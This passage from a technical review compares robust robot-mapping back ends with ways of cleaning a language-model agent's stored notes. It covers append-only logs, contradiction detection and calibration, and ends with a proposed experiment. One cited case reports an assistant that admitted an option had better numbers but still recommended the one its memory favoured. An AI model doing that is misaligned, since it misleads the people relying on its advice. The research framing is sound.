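Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine settings and averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for records alone. With Gemma, it scored slightly below Reflexion on ALFWorld and slightly below the memory with both records and rules on ScienceWorld, where its result varied by about six points between runs. It also made the fewest model calls on average, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for records alone.

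The lead over the other memories could come from the program that selects how to use the records. In a more direct comparison, agents received freshly written guidance in both versions, then stored it in one and discarded it in the other. Agents did better in all four settings when they discarded it. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, they solved 54.7% of tasks when they discarded the guidance and 26.7% when they stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, the difference was only 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

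This shows that storing the rules did harm in those settings, but not that error reproduction caused it. Stored rules might also crowd out better material or apply to too few tasks. A rule that has passed careful tests, as in Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, may still be worth keeping.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an error can survive in the records themselves. Temporary guidance affects what the agent does, and the record of its actions remains after the guidance is gone. The driving agent that Xiong and colleagues studied copied its own wrong paths directly from stored examples, without any rules in between. Correctly recorded outcomes help the agent learn from its failures, but recording outcomes doesn't help when the agent mistakes a failure for a success, as with the meetings that had no participants.

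A log also contains only what the agent tried. If Agent 7 had stopped using Place after a few bad attempts, rederiving its beliefs from the log could show that it had little evidence against Place, but not that Place works.

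## How far the lesson from robot maps carries over

A good back end can recover a correct map from data with hundreds of false loop closures. Whether the same methods could protect an agent's notes depends on five premises:

- The memory has a backbone that the agent can trust, as a robot trusts its odometry.
- Most associations are true.
- False associations conflict measurably with true ones.
- Stated uncertainties mean something.
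- The evidence doesn't depend on what the agent already believes.

If all five held for notes, a false note would stand out against reliable evidence, and the system could switch it off.

### A log as the backbone

The obvious candidate for a backbone is a log that the agent can add to but can't change. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of memory with one that the agent rewrites at every step. They trained Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks on mock websites, such as a shop and a forum. At each step, the AMBER agent sees all its earlier notes and adds a short new one.

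| Memory | Tasks solved, 9B | Tasks solved, 27B | Solved in all five runs, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past reasoning and actions | 28.4% | 44.6% | 15.7% |
| Rewritten at every step | 32.8% | 46.8% | 15.7% |
| Rewritten, with better training examples | 35.6% | not tested | 21.3% |
| Append-only (AMBER) | 36.9% | 48.8% | 20.5% |

With the larger model, the append-only agent's lead over the rewriting agent is smaller than the variation between runs. The rewriting agent also did almost as well on the smaller model when it had better training examples. An agent can therefore learn to preserve its notes, but an append-only rule achieves this with less effort.

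The agents differed most clearly in how they handled their own errors. When a website rejected an invalid action, the rewriting agent recorded the error, but only 26% of its memories still contained it after two steps and under 1% after five. It repeated the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for AMBER.

An append-only log also preserves mistakes, though. The AMBER agent writes each note after choosing an action but before seeing the result, so "saved the new address" may record something that never happened. Because these notes are derived entries, a log of source records, such as the pages themselves, would be a more reliable base, but it is much longer. By step 30, the full history took up 90,000 tokens, compared with 7,400 for a prompt with AMBER's notes. Even a raw log only establishes that a web page contained a claim, not that the claim is true.

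The stronger objection is that odometry not only records events faithfully but also measures where every pose lies relative to every other, so the back end can check any loop closure against odometry alone. The time order of a log provides no such check. For example, a timeout on Monday followed by a report on Tuesday does not determine whether API X works on Friday. A log can therefore constrain beliefs about what happened, but it does little to constrain general rules such as "Place cannot stack blocks".

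### A robot whose object memory depends on its map

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions needs both kinds of memory. To go to "the fire extinguisher", it needs to remember which object that is and where it stands, even after a loop closure has moved that part of the map. *P-PoseMem* (Sier, Salmasi and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory built for this purpose.

Each time the robot detects an object, P-PoseMem stores an event that it never edits. The event contains the object's position relative to the robot at that moment, the uncertainty of that position, an embedding of the image (a list of numbers that can be compared with a text query), and a list of which objects the detected one might be. If a loop closure later changes the estimate of the robot's pose at that moment, the object's place on the map moves with it.

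The solver also removes old poses from the graph to save computation. P-PoseMem keeps a formula for how each removed pose depends on the remaining ones. When someone asks for an object, it draws 64 possible versions of the remaining poses, rebuilds the removed ones from the formulas, and finds the object that best fits the request.

Sier and colleagues tested it on eight drives with 761 loop closures, which moved parts of the map by up to 47 m. They asked 288 questions and counted how often each memory returned a different object from the one returned by a system that had kept the full graph.

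| What the memory keeps | Different object chosen |
|---|---|
| A fixed map coordinate | 18% |
| A position that moves with the map, without uncertainty | 8% |
| A separate uncertainty for each pose | 58% |
| P-PoseMem | 0% |

Keeping uncertainties separate did worst because it loses the connection between errors. Two objects seen from the same pose share that pose's error, so the robot can know their relative position well even when it is unsure where either one is.

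The mathematics nearly guarantees the result of zero, because the solver removed poses only after all the closures had arrived. When the solver removed them during the drive, P-PoseMem chose a different object for 23 questions, compared with 53 for fixed coordinates. Periodically re-solving the full graph reduced the 23 to 6.

A memory can keep giving the same answer and still be wrong. On 120 harder requests, P-PoseMem picked the exact object only 6.7% of the time, about as often as the other memories, because all of them used the same imperfect detector. Sier and colleagues had also checked every loop closure against a laser-based reference, and they note that their measure is "silent on whether a closure was correct". A false loop closure would move the remembered objects to the wrong place along with the poses.

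The design is still useful for agents' notes, because it stores a measurement together with what it was measured from. Instead of "$45,000", an agent could store "10% below last year's budget" with a link to last year's figure. If someone corrects last year's figure, the new budget changes too. But the formulas for removed poses already include the effect of any closure attached to those poses, so undoing a false closure would still require the original links.

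### A majority on every subject

Olivastri and colleagues assume that most loop closures are right, which is reasonable for a well-tuned front end. The assumption is weaker for language-based memory. In *HaluMem*, even the best memory systems got about two entries in five wrong. People checked 200 of the pairs in P-PoseMem that match a phrase to its target object, and 28% of the clear cases relied on an object that the detector had mislabelled.

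These rates are tolerable as long as the false entries disagree with each other. A larger problem is that the agent may have only one note on a subject, such as a supplier's bank account. If that note is wrong, all the evidence about the account is wrong, even if 99% of the memory is right. The Intel map, by contrast, has almost one correct loop closure per pose, and many closures constrain the same stretch.

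A memory can also spread its evidence about one object across several entries. P-PoseMem stored three real fire extinguishers as 18 separate entries in one case and 11 in another. Its matching rule gave the "new object" option a perfect similarity score, so that option often beat a correct match with an existing entry. Sier and colleagues corrected the rule, and the correction merged about a third of the fragments. Splitting one object into six entries is safer than merging two different objects, but it leaves each entry with too few observations to outweigh an error.

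### Finding contradictions between notes

A robot computes the conflict between two loop closures by subtraction. For notes, the simplest substitute is to compare text embeddings, usually by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. But contradictory sentences often have very similar embeddings.

*MATCHA* (Li, Etoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared reference sentences with correct and incorrect alternatives. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the embedding-based measure BERTScore gave correct answers an average score of 84 out of 100 and incorrect ones 81. The paper's own measure, trained specifically to separate contradictions, averaged 63 and 16. With a fixed threshold for accepting sentences, it scored between 58 and 75 on six benchmarks, where 100 is perfect and accepting every sentence scores 33. The paper did not test large language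 models as judges.

A small gap between averages doesn't prove that embeddings lack the necessary information, since a better threshold might still separate the two groups. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) describes one deployed check that was supposed to raise an alarm when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The check missed all 56 edits that did so, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". That pair had a similarity of 0.96, and the alarm was set to go off only below 0.60.

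Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase can change nearly every word. When Frias compared sentences with equal word overlap, the two best embedding set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Some embeddings therefore contain information that distinguishes the two, but the best threshold varied with overlap. A rule that accounted for overlap had a balanced accuracy of 75% on the first test texts and 53% on separately written ones, where guessing gives 50%. The test sets had only ten pairs in each category.

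*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that additional training on synthetic examples made text encoders significantly better at handling negation. But notes can contradict each other without containing a negation, as with "backups go to server A" and "backups go to server B".

Language models can compare meaning more directly, but they still struggle with conflicts. In *SubtleMemory*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid related facts in long conversation histories. Some facts complemented each other, some differed in a subtle detail, and some could not both be true. When facts contradicted each other, the assistant had to recognise the conflict and deal with the uncertainty. Given exactly the right conversations, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 69% of these cases, compared with 95% for subtle differences. The best separate memory system reached 50% on contradictions. The result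 depends heavily on the model, since the smaller gpt-oss-120b managed 42% with the right conversations, and GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models.

An agent may also read both claims without comparing them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicts in collections of business documents by changing a number in some places but not others. They asked agents to report anything that looked like a problem. Single agents read both versions in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%.

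The average combines two different failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 read both versions in 21% of cases and flagged the conflict in 16%, so it caught most of the conflicts it could have seen. GPT-5.6 Luna also flagged 16%, but it had read both versions in 70%. An agent asked directly to compare two particular statements would probably do better than either, because these agents had a whole report to write.

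Asking a model whether each pair of notes conflicts takes a lot of computation. A memory with 1,000 notes has 499,500 pairs, and a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would report about 5,000 conflicts among notes that agree. Similarity search can help because contradictory notes tend to look alike. Comparing each note only with its ten nearest neighbours takes at most 10,000 judgements and produces about 100 false alarms. But it would miss contradictions phrased in very different words. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) found that similarity between stretches of conversation could not predict whether the evidence in them was compatible.

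Like loop closures, notes can agree in pairs and still conflict as a group. "Only Ana can release software", "Ana was away all week" and "the software went out on Wednesday" can't all be true, but any two of them can. A system that checked notes in groups of three would have to check 166 million groups in the same memory.

### What stated uncertainties are worth

A robot's uncertainties are at least in the same units as its errors, so engineers can check them. In P-PoseMem, the uncertainties were far too small. Regions that should have contained an object 95% of the time contained it only 33% of the time. Multiplying the stated uncertainties by four raised this to 89%, and by eight to 98%.

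Such a mistake can disable a consistency test. If real errors in one dimension are four times as large as stated, a chi-square test meant to reject 5% of true links would reject about 62% of them. Robot maps therefore don't satisfy this premise automatically, but a few reference measurements can reveal the problem, and scaling the stated errors by a single factor may fix much of it.

A written note often has no error estimate, and the words that expressed doubt may disappear when the system stores it. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies memories that turn hearsay into fact. The researchers asked a language model whether each stored version would mislead a later reader. On memories from a real extraction system, the model missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged. It mostly checked whether the main claim was still there and overlooked the missing doubt. A stronger model did better but still missed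 some, and a different prompt might help further.

Multiplying every confidence score by the same factor would not correct scores based on wording, because Singh's scenarios included false statements worded confidently and true ones worded hesitantly. A system could instead record how often each kind of source turns out to be right. That would work for sources it can check regularly, such as a calendar service, but much less well for a user's recollections.

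### Evidence that depends on belief

A laser scanner measures the same distances whatever the map contains, so new scans can reveal an old mistake in the map. But an agent that avoids API X because of an old note gets no new results to check the note against.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a robot also chooses where to drive. If a false loop closure puts a wall across an open corridor in the map, the robot may plan a route around it and never scan the corridor. The robot's beliefs also affect how it interprets what it sees. P-PoseMem matches a new observation to an existing object only if the observation falls within a region around the object's estimated position. If the map is ten metres off, the observation can fall outside the right object's region, and the system then creates a new object. P-PoseMem reduces this risk by recomputing the matches from the stored measurements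 for every new set of possible poses.

The robot's false belief affects which measurements it takes and how it labels them, but doesn't alter the measured distances. A language model reads new evidence alongside its old notes, and the notes can change what it concludes from that evidence. In one case from *MemSyco-Bench*, an assistant acknowledged that an option called Boreal had better numbers but still recommended Atlas, which its memory favoured. In another, it acknowledged that a quotation might not be Einstein's but still presented him as the main candidate. If the assistant then stores its conclusion as new evidence, the old belief has shaped that evidence.

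Agents could regain some of this independence by having a separate model extract facts from new records without access to the old notes. They would still occasionally need to try an action to gain information, as a robot might drive down a doubtful corridor to check it.

### A direct test

None of these studies applies a robust pose-graph method to a language-model agent's notes. A test could start with long histories in which the researchers know every true answer. *MemConflict* (2026) provides conversations with facts that change, clash, or hold only under certain conditions. Researchers could use Zhang and colleagues' method to add false values in known places and trace whether the agent reads them.

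The researchers would keep the source records unchanged and let the agent derive its notes from them. They would then insert false notes, from a single one up to half of the memory. Some should be unrelated, some should agree with each other, and some should be copies from one source. A language model would score how strongly each note conflicts with the records and with other notes, and the system would choose which notes to keep by minimising

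Σ *a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Φ × (number of notes switched off)

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if note *i* is on and 0 if it is off, *a*ᵢ is its conflict with the source records, and *c*ᵢⱼ is its conflict with note *j*, with each pair counted once. The last term is the same kind of switch-off penalty as in a robot's back end.

Suppose one false note conflicts with three true ones, each conflict carries a penalty of 2, and Φ, the penalty for dropping a note, is 1. Keeping all four notes gives a total penalty of 6, dropping the true ones gives 3, and dropping the false one gives 1, so the method correctly drops the false note. If the agent has made four copies of the false note, dropping them gives a penalty of 4, so the method drops the three true notes instead. Grouping copies by source before solving would prevent this. The method would never remove a false note that conflicts with nothing, because keeping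 it adds no penalty.

The same histories should go through several alternatives:

- no cleaning
- keeping the newest note on each subject
- a language model that reviews the notes with the same computing budget
- the switches, with conflict scores from a language model
- the switches, with the true conflicts supplied by the researchers

If the switches work only when they are given the true conflicts, the weak point is detecting contradictions. If they fail even then, better detection won't be enough. The researchers should also test one version without the source records and another with scrambled conflict scores, to see how much the method relies on each.

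A test should mainly measure how well the agent does its work over many later sessions, and also count the false notes removed and true notes lost. It should include memories with no false notes, since a cleaning method can damage those too. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% requires about 390 independent cases per method, so dozens of conflicts in a few shared histories would not be enough.

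In the first round, every agent should receive the same later evidence, whatever it believes. In the second, the agents should choose their own actions. If a method removes false notes only in the first round, it can use contrary evidence when it arrives, but its agents don't look for it.
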